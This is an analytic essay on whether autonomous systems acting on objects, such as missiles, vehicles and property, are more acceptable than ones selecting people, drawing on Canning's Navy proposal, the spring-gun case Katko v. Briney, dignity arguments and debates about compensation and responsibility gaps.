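# Whether autonomy is more acceptable when machines act on objects than when they act on people

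## What it means for an autonomous system to act on an object or on a person

Autonomous systems are machines that, once switched on, act without further human approval. Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles in this way, security software blocks malware, and trading programs buy and sell shares. Many people accept all of these but reject a machine that selects and kills people. One common explanation is that the accepted machines act on objects rather than people. Weapons engineers, defence officials and philosophers have all relied on some form of this explanation. Whether it holds depends on what it means for a machine to act on an object.

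Autonomy here means a system's ability, once activated, to select what to act on and to act without further human approval. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) very similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Neither definition requires intelligence, and the philosophers Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that landmines and purely mechanical devices qualify. Selection in this sense involves no deliberation, since the machine fires when a sensor reading meets a condition.

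Human approval can also take several forms. Officials can approve a design before anyone uses it, a commander can approve switching the system on, an operator can watch the system, ready to override it, or someone can approve each action as it comes up. The dispute over objects and people is mostly about this last form.

The word "target" is more ambiguous, because it can refer to what the system selects, what it physically changes, or who bears the result. An interceptor that destroys a missile above a town selects the missile and breaks it apart, but if the fragments land on a street, the people there bear the result. These three can differ even more with jamming. A jammer that floods an area with radio noise may select no particular vehicle and leave every machine in the area intact, but a pilot who loses navigation as a result can die. Lundgren and Wood consider such risks as real as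 those of explosives, although the harm comes through failed navigation or mistaken identification.

This report classifies actions by the target the system selects. An action is object-directed if the system selects a thing, such as a missile, a computer, a market order or a power line, and person-directed if it selects a human being. A second-order effect is harm to people that results from what a system did to an object, without the system having selected those people. An anti-materiel weapon is one that its makers designed to damage equipment or structures, whether or not people are in or near them. An anti-personnel weapon is one that its makers designed, or its users employ, to strike people directly.

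Sorting autonomous systems by what they select as targets is convenient, because a designer can fix in advance what a machine selects but can only estimate who will be harmed. Systems can also be sorted by their results. Government experts negotiating at the United Nations recently agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this definition includes systems that target only equipment, because debris can fall on inhabited areas. Their objection is fair as a point about classification, but the debris is no less dangerous to the people underneath.

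### The argument and its three versions

Set out in steps, the argument for treating objects differently runs as follows:

1. People have claims on others that objects do not have.
2. Owners can usually repair or replace a damaged object, or accept money for it, and nobody can do the same for a death.
3. Objects are easier to identify correctly than people are.
4. So autonomy needs less human approval when it acts on objects than when it acts on people.

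The second and third premises concern the harm done by errors. Let *p* be the chance of a false positive, in which the system wrongly classifies something as a target, when the machine acts alone. Let *q* be that chance when a human approves the action first, *L* the loss that a false positive causes, and *c* the loss from stopping to ask, including whatever gets through during the delay. Asking is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If objects are repairable, *L* is small. If they are easy to identify, *p* is small, and a human check has little left to correct. Lundgren and Wood give no error rates, but they offer two reasons why objects are easy to identify: types of vehicle and weapon carry distinctive markers, and machines are generally more reliable at recognising them than at working out whether a human being is a combatant.

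The first premise does not fit into this sum. If people have a claim not to have a machine choose them to be killed, a machine that did so would wrong them even if it never made a mistake. Defenders of this claim usually put it in terms of dignity.

The sum also shows how easily other considerations can be mistaken for support for the argument. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, *c* is enormous, which is a reason to let the machine act alone whatever the target is. People who approve of missile defence may be responding to the urgency, or to the gun defending a crew, as much as to the missile being an object.

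The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if acting on an object does not harm people, and it can harm them in six ways. A system may mistake an airliner for a missile, or a person for a piece of equipment. The object may have people inside it. People elsewhere may depend on it, as a hospital depends on a power line. Somebody may lose their livelihood when it is destroyed. Removing a post or an account may silence the person who was speaking through it. And a government that loses a machine may retaliate against people and escalate the conflict. In all six cases, the true value of *L* is more than the price of the object.

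How much this weakens the conclusion depends on which version of it one holds. The comparative version is only that, other things equal, autonomy is less troubling when the target is an object. Lundgren and Wood hold something like this view. They call the deployment of anti-materiel systems "less fraught" and the need to regulate them less urgent, but accept that such systems may kill vehicle crews, possibly by design.

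The threshold version is stronger. It puts object-directed action below a line, so that a machine may take it without a person approving each case. American policy has contained a limited form of this since 2012, when a Department of Defense directive let autonomous weapons under human supervision defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 directive replaced it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the newer text exempts several kinds of system from senior-level review, among them supervised weapons that intercept such attacks by engaging "materiel targets". (The review examines the weapon system; it is not a check on each strike.)

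The directive's permission also depends on supervision, urgency and defence, so it isn't evidence that officials think autonomy is acceptable whenever the target is an object. But the 2012 wording suggests that a human target was enough to rule out autonomous action. A crowd rushing the gate of a base may leave as little time to respond as a salvo of rockets, yet the directive treated the two differently.

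The categorical version holds that autonomy directed at objects raises no special problem. Few official texts take a position close to this. The 2023 directive excludes systems for cyberspace operations, according to the scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. The same sentence also excludes mines, some of which are designed to kill whoever steps on them, so the exclusions may just reflect the existence of other rules rather than a judgement that software used against software needs no special rule.

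One serious counterexample refutes the categorical version. The threshold version fails for any class of actions on objects whose indirect effects are as grave as the harms that put actions on people above the threshold. The comparative version is much harder to refute, but it is less useful because it applies only when other things are equal, which is rare.

### Canning's proposal

The threshold version had an unusually explicit defender in the US Navy, John Canning. His 2006 slides from the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, proposed: "Let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". The question went back to a meeting at Dahlgren in September 2003. Canning recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009) that government lawyers came to discuss what it would take to produce armed machines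 that could decide for themselves when to fire.

Canning's starting point was partly economic. To avoid killing someone by accident, the military kept an operator in the firing loop of every armed unmanned system, in effect "welded" to it. He called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted to use such systems in large numbers. He proposed removing the operator on the condition that the machines act only on objects.

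His table of permitted targets begins with the law of armed conflict, under which forces may attack a person or a thing that counts as a military objective. It then takes the people out:

| What the law allows forces to attack | What Canning's autonomous system may select |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the thing | The thing, but not the person |
| Only the thing | The thing |
| Only the person | Nothing ("Won't Target") |
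| Neither | Nothing ("Can't Target") |

The difference between "won't" and "can't" is deliberate. Where only the person is a lawful target, the autonomous system would not fire, even though the law would permit an attack. A human could still take over, because Canning wanted each machine to have a "Dial-a-Level" control. It would destroy weapons autonomously but be operated remotely when commanders needed to strike a person, for example to disable a command structure. The same machine could therefore use the same guns for both, and whether its autonomy was directed at objects would depend on a setting.

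The hard case for this scheme is a soldier holding a rifle. Canning quotes an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who says that in many situations forces could target the soldier, the gun or both, and that legally there is no difference. Canning welcomes this because it leaves designers free to choose the gun. But a shell that destroys a rifle would probably also injure the soldier holding it. The slides offer a partial answer, in which the machine would tell the soldier that his weapon had become a target and use non-lethal devices to drive him away before destroying it, so that he would die only if he kept using it.

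A machine that warns soldiers and targets their weapons really differs from one that hunts the soldiers themselves, at least where they hear the warning, understand it and have somewhere to go. Canning acknowledges that the deaths won't stop: "People may still die, but as a secondary consequence". How much calling a death "secondary" excuses it is a question about intention, and he assumes an answer when he describes aiming at the bow or the arrow and sparing the archer.

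Some of the precedents he lists go beyond machines targeting machines. Patriot batteries and the automatic mode of the Aegis air-defence system engage incoming threats. The Phalanx gun does the same at close range, though it can fire on aircraft as well as missiles. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile searched for ships, and the CAPTOR mine launched a homing torpedo at submarines. Ships and submarines have crews, so these last two are precedents for selecting an object and killing the people in it. A slide about protecting the robots also recommends that they "kill the source" of incoming fire, on the ground that the enemy has already shown hostile intent. If the source is a man with a rifle, the slides don't make clear whether the robot should aim at the man or the rifle.

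### The spring gun

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire when somebody disturbs a wire or similar mechanism. It is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be, and it shows the difference between what a machine protects and what it targets.

The facts of *Katko v. Briney* (1971) were largely undisputed. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. In June 1967 they fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom doorknob, so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun. The following month Marvin Katko entered the house looking for old bottles and fruit jars, opened the bedroom door, and was shot. He lost much of his lower leg, including part of the shinbone. A jury awarded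 him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment.

The Brineys set the gun to protect household goods, but its target was whoever opened the door. Calling it a property-protection system would be accurate but would leave out that it shot Katko. Although a moving doorknob triggered the gun, they had pointed the barrel at the place where a person would be standing. The state's current criminal law explicitly covers traps meant for people. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it an offence to set a trap that can cause serious injury and "is intended to be sprung by a person".

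The judges' reasoning supports the argument's first premise. The Supreme Court of Iowa relied on the principle that the law values human safety above property rights, and added that an owner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Justice Larson dissented. The Brineys had testified that they only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought a jury should have decided whether they intended to shoot anyone. Their intent affects how much to blame them but not what the gun selected, since the wire worked the same way whatever they had in mind.

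Other writers objected to spring guns because no person is there to decide whether to fire. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, observed that an owner who is present can tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, give a warning and use only as much force as the intrusion calls for, while a spring gun can do none of this. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a man who had wired a pistol to his garage door, where it shot a sixteen-year-old in the face. The owner argued that he could lawfully have fired had he been at home. The court disagreed, pointing out that a person who is present might realise that deadly force is unnecessary. It was also concerned that children, firemen or policemen might open such a door.

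But the law did not forbid every unattended device that hurts people. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American case that held an owner liable for a trespasser's injuries from barbed wire or a spiked railing. These injuries are minor, and trespassers can usually see such barriers or know to expect them. The severity of the injury and the presence of warning mattered, as well as the fact that the victim was a person. This is a reason to take the "other things equal" in the comparative version seriously.

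Defenders of spring guns replied, according to the legal text *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, that if the law permits a householder to use deadly force, it should not matter whether the householder or a device applies it, and that an elderly or infirm person may need the device more. This argument is weak for a gun triggered by a wire on a doorknob, which treats a fireman and a burglar alike. It would be stronger for a machine that could tell them apart, and *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) already applies the Iowa case to robot guards. Better sensors would answer part of Bohlen and Burns's objection. They would not have helped the Brineys, because Katko really was a thief, and the court held that protecting fruit jars did not justify the injury to his leg.

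## Dignity and respect as reasons to keep machines from targeting people

Marvin Katko's injury would have been the same if Edward Briney had fired the shotgun himself instead of rigging it to the bedroom door. People who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity think the two shootings would still differ in a way that matters. They hold that every person has a claim not to be selected as a target by a machine, and that objects such as missiles and computers have no claims against anybody.

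The contrast goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. He attributed dignity only to morality, and to human beings insofar as they are capable of morality.

Kant's contrast combines two ideas. The first is that nothing can replace a person, which is a reason to treat the loss from a wrongful death as enormous. The second is that a person has standing to make demands on others, and only this idea could rule out letting a machine target people even if it never made a mistake.

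Almost every writer in this debate accepts that soldiers may kill each other in war, so an argument from dignity can't rest on an objection to killing itself. It needs a reason why killing by machine is wrong that doesn't apply equally to killing by soldiers.

### A human decision for every death

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it might be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even when the targets are enemy fighters. He supposed for the sake of argument that the robots could obey the law of war and would save lives overall.

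Heyns argued roughly that most legal and moral codes assume a human makes the decision to end a life. In his view, that person should weigh the loss of life and accept responsibility for it. Machines can do neither, because they "lack morality and mortality". Letting them decide therefore removes the deliberation that killing requires, and he held that greater accuracy cannot make up for that.

He drew partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human being to decide on each use of lethal force. According to Asaro, a killing without that decision is arbitrary, even if the machine chose well. He compares this to a courtroom, where a defendant is entitled both to the correct verdict and to have somebody consider whether the rule really fits the case. A program that always reached the correct verdict would still not give the defendant that consideration.

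Both arguments extend beyond weapons that target people. Heyns's opening assumption covers decisions to take life "or to subject people to other grave consequences", and a decision about a power line could have such consequences. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated eviction, foreclosure and limits on speech, where the system may act on a house or an online post. Under both arguments, a machine may still shoot down an uncrewed missile over open water. But Heyns's list of weapons already in use includes the Phalanx gun, which also engages aircraft, and he did not count it as having full lethal autonomy. If each death requires a human decision, that includes the death of a pilot whose aircraft the gun shoots down.

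### What a sensor registers

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, makes an argument that seems to fit the distinction between people and objects much better. *Machines not targeting people* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) describes how designers of sensor-based weapons encode a concept such as "tank" or "person" as a target profile, a pattern of sensor data such as a heat shape. The weapon applies force when incoming data match the profile. Nothing in this process recognises a human being as a human being, and Richard Moyes calls the result a "reduction of people to objects". The objection applies to soldiers as well as civilians, so clearing civilians out of an area doesn't answer it.

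Reducing a tank to a pattern of data does not demean the tank, but there may be people inside it. A weapon that recognises the tank does not represent the crew at all. It is not obvious that a soldier should feel more respected by a weapon that failed to detect him than by one that detected him as a warm outline.

Minor and colleagues leave other rules to cover vehicles and buildings with people inside. Article 36 conceded in an earlier policy note, *Targeting people* (2019), that many of its objections apply equally to anti-materiel weapons, though it thought those weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances.

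The group also has practical reasons for wanting to ban sensors that target people. Such a ban is easy to state, and Moyes expects its clarity to put pressure even on governments that refuse to sign it. A system that sorted people into targets and non-targets would also probably reproduce prejudice. Some militaries already presume that men of a certain age are fighters, and facial recognition makes more errors with women and people of colour.

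These are good reasons for treating people differently from objects, but they concern politics and error rather than dignity. The argument from prejudice has little force against a weapon that fires at every human outline it detects, so the dignity objection to that weapon needs its own justification.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, looked for an objection that would hold even if machines identified their targets well. He conceded that in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on tanks, machines might distinguish military from civilian systems more reliably than people do.

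Sparrow bases his objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, "must be aimed at him as a subject". Sparrow applies this to the rule against attacking civilians. An attacker who asks whether the man in front of her is a combatant already treats him as someone who might have a right not to be shot. When the weapon picks the target, nobody asks that question, and Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the man should live or die.

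Nobody owes this kind of respect to a missile, so the argument does exempt some objects. But Sparrow meant it to hold for attacks on tanks, ships and aircraft too, the very cases in which identification is easiest. For him it matters that people die, whether or not the sensor was looking for them. (He sets the Phalanx aside for a different reason. He counts a weapon as autonomous only if some uncertainty remains about what it will attack even when it works perfectly.)

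Sparrow then raises a problem for his own argument. A robot that isn't a moral agent seems to be a tool, which would make the officer who launched it the killer. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If those killings can be compatible with respect, it is hard to see why a killing by robot could not be.

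Sparrow therefore falls back on what sending a robot to kill someone expresses. Mutilating a soldier's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt, and which acts show contempt depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots with a licence to kill people, and takes it as evidence that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "(much) weaker" than critics would like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to support a treaty.

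### Artillery, mines and familiarity

Other philosophers have argued more forcefully from the comparison with older weapons. Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons violate their victims' dignity no more than other weapons that do the same harm. Amanda Sharkey favours restrictions on autonomous weapons, but she concluded in 2019 that dignity alone is a poor basis for such restrictions, partly because the objection also applies to other weapons.

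A defender of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with landmines. Heyns did, and he counted the objection to machines with power over life and death among the reasons for the ban on landmines. The comparison with artillery is harder to answer because few people want to ban artillery. A gunner decides to carry out a particular strike at a particular moment, whereas a sensor-triggered weapon strikes whoever sets off its sensor, whenever that happens. This difference is real, but it hardly shows that the gunner respects the people being shelled.

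Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the objection will fade, as it did for artillery. They say only nostalgia for medieval chivalry would now lead anyone to call artillery unethical, and they expect robots to become just as ordinary, giving the supermarket self-checkout as an everyday example. Since Sparrow lets custom settle part of what respect requires, a change of custom would remove much of his objection.

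This is a prediction, and the history of anti-personnel mines counts against it. Governments agreed to ban the mines in 1997, after armies had used them for decades. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody can know whether killer robots will become normal.

Their main argument concerns the risk to civilians. They hold that an attacking force may include the robots only if a civilian's risk of wrongful death is then lower than it would be with an entirely human force, and as low as technology allows.

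Simpson and Müller consider how risk is distributed as well as how many deaths are expected. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. They find this objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. Another policy removes all risk from 10 million people and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think robots that met their conditions would be like this second policy.

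If they are right, the fact that a machine will sometimes kill civilians does not by itself make using it wrong. But they present their conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so they have not shown that killing by machine is permissible. Their calculation also assumes that enemy soldiers have no complaint about being killed, which defenders of dignity dispute when the killer is a machine.

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) objects that almost every argument against these weapons also counts against driverless cars, which philosophers tend to welcome. This is a fair reply to worries about hacking and malfunction. It has less force against the argument from respect, because a driverless car may kill a pedestrian, but nobody deploys it to look for people to kill. The comparison is closer when a crash is unavoidable and the software has to choose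 whom to hit, a case Dombrovszki also raises. Usually, though, the car endangers people without selecting them, and many people feel that this difference matters.

### The martial contract

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, share Sparrow's sense that killing by machine is disrespectful but think he is mistaken about why. They first argue that a soldier does not wrong an enemy soldier by shooting him because both are party to an unsigned "martial contract". By enlisting, a soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same claim in return. He does not give it up to everyone, so a civilian who murdered him would still wrong him.

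They argue that a soldier can give up his right not to be attacked only to someone capable of bearing duties, who can see reasons to hold fire as well as reasons to shoot. In their view, a machine cannot understand what a life is worth to the person living it, because it has no projects and no death to fear. An officer also cannot pass his permission to attack on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial papers cannot send them to another firm without her agreement. They conclude that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon breaks the contract, and that a soldier wounded by it can reasonably resent him.

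This explains the intuition better than Sparrow does in one respect, because artillery and cruise missiles are no longer a problem. However far away the target is, a human being selects it. The price is that the explanation relies on the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, which many philosophers now reject. Skerker and colleagues do not defend the doctrine at length. They suggest that soldiers who believe it will feel the aversion whether or not it is true. (One of the three admits to finding death by robot no more horrible than death by terrorist.)

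The contract gives an odd result for simple weapons. Skerker and colleagues grant that an autonomous weapon too crude to follow the rules of war is only a tool, and that the person who uses it does the killing. Their objection therefore applies to a sophisticated robot that can recognise a surrender but not to a landmine, even though most people would probably rather face the robot.

The objection also extends beyond attacks on people, because the contract protects anyone whose life depends on the decision to attack, not only the people a weapon selects. Skerker and colleagues hold that civilians give up a claim against being endangered by a proportionate attack, but again only to someone who can appreciate what their lives are worth. On this view, a sophisticated machine that decided to bomb a bridge would wrong the bystanders it killed, even though it had selected only the bridge. The objection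 would not apply to an attack on an empty truck in a desert, since no life is at stake.

### Objects that money cannot replace

The other half of the first premise is that objects have no claims of their own. This is hard to deny for a tank. A medieval library is a harder case because it has no equivalent, and Kant held that what has no equivalent is above price. In *Stones and Lives*, the philosophers Helen Frowe and Derek Matravers ask when armies may put people at risk to protect such heritage, and they reject the view that protecting heritage never conflicts with protecting people. If the two can conflict, somebody has to decide how much risk to people is justified to protect a building, and it would be strange to require a human decision before attacking any soldier but not before attacking the library.

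Still, nobody can disrespect a library in Nagel's sense, because a library has no point of view. Burning it wrongs the people who use it and those who would have inherited it. Heritage therefore weakens the second premise, about repair and compensation, but not the first.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin found the same problem in more ordinary things. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), she observed that insurance money can make up for the theft of a wedding ring from a jeweller's stock, but not from someone who had worn it for years. She called the jeweller's ring fungible property and the wearer's ring personal property, and argued that personal property deserves stronger protection unless the owner's attachment to it is unhealthy.

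Radin's example complicates the case for letting machines act on objects without approval. The two rings may be physically identical, so no sensor could tell them apart. The same is true of two laptops, one of which holds the only photographs of somebody's dead child. A system could identify an object perfectly without any information about what its loss would mean to someone.

### What people think of autonomous killing

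If custom helps to decide what counts as disrespect, it matters what people actually think. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and in how much the AI did without a human:

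| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

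In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) These ratings suggest unease more than the revulsion Sparrow's argument relies on. They may also understate the opposition, because the question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more principled resistance.

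The survey also measured principled opposition, for example by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses overall, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. A belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support much more strongly, at 0.74. So something like the dignity objection exists among the public, mainly towards the lethal systems that philosophers have in mind, but it isn't the main influence on what people will accept.

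The survey did not separately vary whether the target was a person or an object. The jamming drones act on communications, but "enemy units" could be infantry, tanks or other drones, so some respondents may have pictured a platoon and others a column of empty vehicles. The two autonomous uses also differ in lethality, so the gap between them cannot show how much the type of target matters. To find that out, researchers would have to describe two equally lethal and autonomous systems that differ only in whether they target soldiers or their vehicles.

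## Repair, compensation and responsibility when property is damaged

Someone who sees no special indignity in being killed by a machine may still want a human to approve the killing, because death is permanent. The argument's second premise reflects this concern: people can usually make up for the loss of an object but not for a death. If the premise is true, people can remedy most of the mistakes a machine makes with objects, so there is less need to check each action beforehand.

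But putting a loss right can mean several things. A loss is reversible if somebody can restore the object to its earlier state, as when a technician reloads files from last night's backup. It is compensable if money can leave the owner no worse off, as when a delivery firm receives the price of a wrecked van. It is insurable if many owners can each pay a little in advance to cover whichever of them suffers it.

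Only reversal removes the loss. If an army's drone destroys the wrong van and the army pays for it, the firm that owned the van is as well off as before, but there is one van fewer and taxpayers have borne the cost. Insurance spreads the cost among everyone who pays premiums. In the comparison of the benefit of a human check with the harm from delay, *L* is the whole loss from a false positive, whoever bears it. A designer who sets *L* close to zero because the owner has insurance is underestimating that loss.

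A loss can also have some of these properties without the others. Nobody can restore a crushed van, but its owner can insure against the loss and accept money for it. The wedding ring in Radin's example is insurable because a jeweller can price it, but the payment doesn't compensate the wearer. In a war, the van's owner may get nothing, because property insurers commonly exclude war damage and the law of war doesn't oblige an army to pay for damage it did lawfully.

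Software also makes insurance harder. An insurer can afford to cover house fires because only a few houses burn in any one week, but a thousand copies of one program can misread the same input on the same afternoon, so that every customer claims at once.

Reversal is often incomplete too. An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, and a platform can restore a post after an appeal, but the trader and the writer don't get back the time they lost before the correction.

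Some damage to property can be neither repaired nor compensated. For example, a hospital freezer in a city at war might hold tumour samples that doctors took over thirty years from patients who have since died. If a drone mistakes the hospital's generator for a military one and destroys it, the samples thaw. Nobody can collect them again, money could replace the freezer but not the samples, and the hospital's insurance policy excludes war. Such cases are rare, and the premise is only that damage to objects can usually be put right. Still, a target being an object doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix the mistake.

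### Blame when nobody intended the damage

People whose property a machine damages may also want somebody to take responsibility. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons worry about a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no human deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Sparrow thought the least we owe our enemies is "that someone should accept responsibility for their deaths".

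In 2022 the ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard listed four conditions that a person must meet before blame is fair:

1. Intention: the person meant to bring about the effect.
2. Causation: the person's decision caused it.
3. Understanding: the person could grasp what the decision would lead to, and what blame or praise would follow.
4. Choice: the person could have decided otherwise.

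They set the fourth aside because it raises a question about free will in general. An unpredictable system threatens the other three, and a system can be unpredictable without being faulty. They borrow the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may work perfectly, but the people who send it in don't know what it will find, so they don't know exactly what it will do. If such a drone carried explosives and blew up a village's water pump, its commander would have helped cause the damage without intending or foreseeing it.

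Others think the responsibility gap is mostly an illusion. Wood (2024) holds that in almost every case some human is plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This is convincing if the commander knew the drone was likely to hit something it shouldn't, but less so if she took every precaution anyone could think of, because it is then hard to say what she did wrong. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment.

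Where money can compensate for the loss, the gap matters less, because a government can pay without blaming anyone. A village with a new pump may not care much whose fault it was that the old one blew up. A payment to a dead man's family settles far less. But the hospital's position is closer to the family's, and an honest admission of fault may be the most it can get.

### The moral gambit

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 to close the responsibility gap by having a person of high standing volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility attached to an office exists in name only and may produce scapegoats. Their own proposal is similar but more personal.

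Some writers describe accepting responsibility for an autonomous weapon as a moral gambit. Someone who designs, builds or deploys the weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted, but goes ahead and accepts the blame for whatever happens. No superior can order a person to take this gambit, and whoever takes it must accept the blame as a judgement on their own character, not only in their official role.

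Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this for non-lethal systems, which they take to include weapons meant to destroy or disable equipment. They would forbid it for lethal ones, because the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and using a weapon that selects people unpredictably is incompatible with that immunity. For soldiers, Taddeo and Blanchard borrow the martial contract from Skerker and colleagues. Even if soldiers have given up their claim not to be attacked, they did so expecting that an enemy would kill them intentionally and within the rules, not as the result of an officer's gamble.

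The officer's willingness to accept blame does not obviously help the victim, whether that is the warehouse owner or the soldier. Neither agreed to the risk. If an officer may risk the warehouse, the main reason must be that somebody can repair or pay for the damage, so the permission depends on the second premise.

Taddeo and Blanchard attach eight safeguards to the permission. Armed forces should buy systems that people can interpret directly, assess how predictable they are, and make sure the people who decide on their use understand the technology and the place where it will operate. These decision-makers should have traceable information about how developers built the weapon, and should justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits. Armed forces should also guard against lethal effects, for example with a remote switch, set up a process for redress, and audit the weapons and how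 they buy them. Most of these measures make mistakes less likely, but only redress does much for the owner after a mistake has happened.

The proposal's weak point is how it classifies weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard call a system lethal or non-lethal according to the purpose of its use, and they admit that a non-lethal one may kill. A drone sent to destroy radar dishes therefore counts as non-lethal even if a technician is repairing one of them. To address this, they make permission depend on assurance that the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible, but they leave the acceptable level of risk to further work. If radar sites usually have staff, the lowest possible risk may still be high.

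Their reasoning about soldiers makes this harder to defend. They object to lethal systems partly because soldiers haven't agreed to die through a machine's unintended behaviour. Yet the technician on the ladder dies in just that way, since nobody sent the drone to kill anyone. Death for death, the objection is at least as strong against the weapon they permit as against the one they forbid. They could reply that weapons aimed at equipment kill people less often. That is plausible, but the permission would then depend on how many deaths to expect, and a weapon aimed at equipment in a crowded place could fail the test. (Whether it is easier to justify a death that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend is a separate question, and it is most pressing for vehicles with crews.)

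Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, accepts the ban on lethal gambits for the sake of argument and asks what happens to an officer who loses a permitted one. If nothing happens, the officer risked very little by accepting the blame. Chomanski thinks meaningful responsibility requires some adverse consequence, whether legal, professional or reputational, and doubts that armed forces would impose one. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon acknowledged a tragic mistake and punished nobody. The strike was not a gambit with an autonomous weapon, but if ten widely reported deaths led to no punishment, armed forces are unlikely to punish an officer for wrongly destroying a warehouse.

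Chomanski also considers what would happen if accountability did work. Officers might then refuse to use a weapon that would save lives, because people rarely blame an official for deaths caused by waiting. Henry Miller, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to approve a genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

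An army is unlikely to be both too lenient and too strict about the same decision. Leniency seems the bigger danger when property is damaged, because the evidence for it comes from how armed forces treat their own mistakes. The evidence for excessive caution comes mainly from a drug regulator, though Chomanski also cites UN peacekeepers who feared punishment for acting more than for doing nothing.

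### How many lost objects equal a death

Suppose a rule requiring human approval would prevent one death a year, but its delays would let malware destroy thousands of laptops. Whether the rule is worth having seems to depend on how many destroyed laptops would be as bad as one death.

Economists have a standard way to put a monetary value on preventing deaths, called the value of a statistical life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying and would each pay $900 to remove it. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. If a laptop costs $900, a death is equal to 10,000 laptops by this measure. However, each of these people is trading their own money against their own risk, so it doesn't follow that 10,000 people may keep their laptops if that means a particular stranger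 dies.

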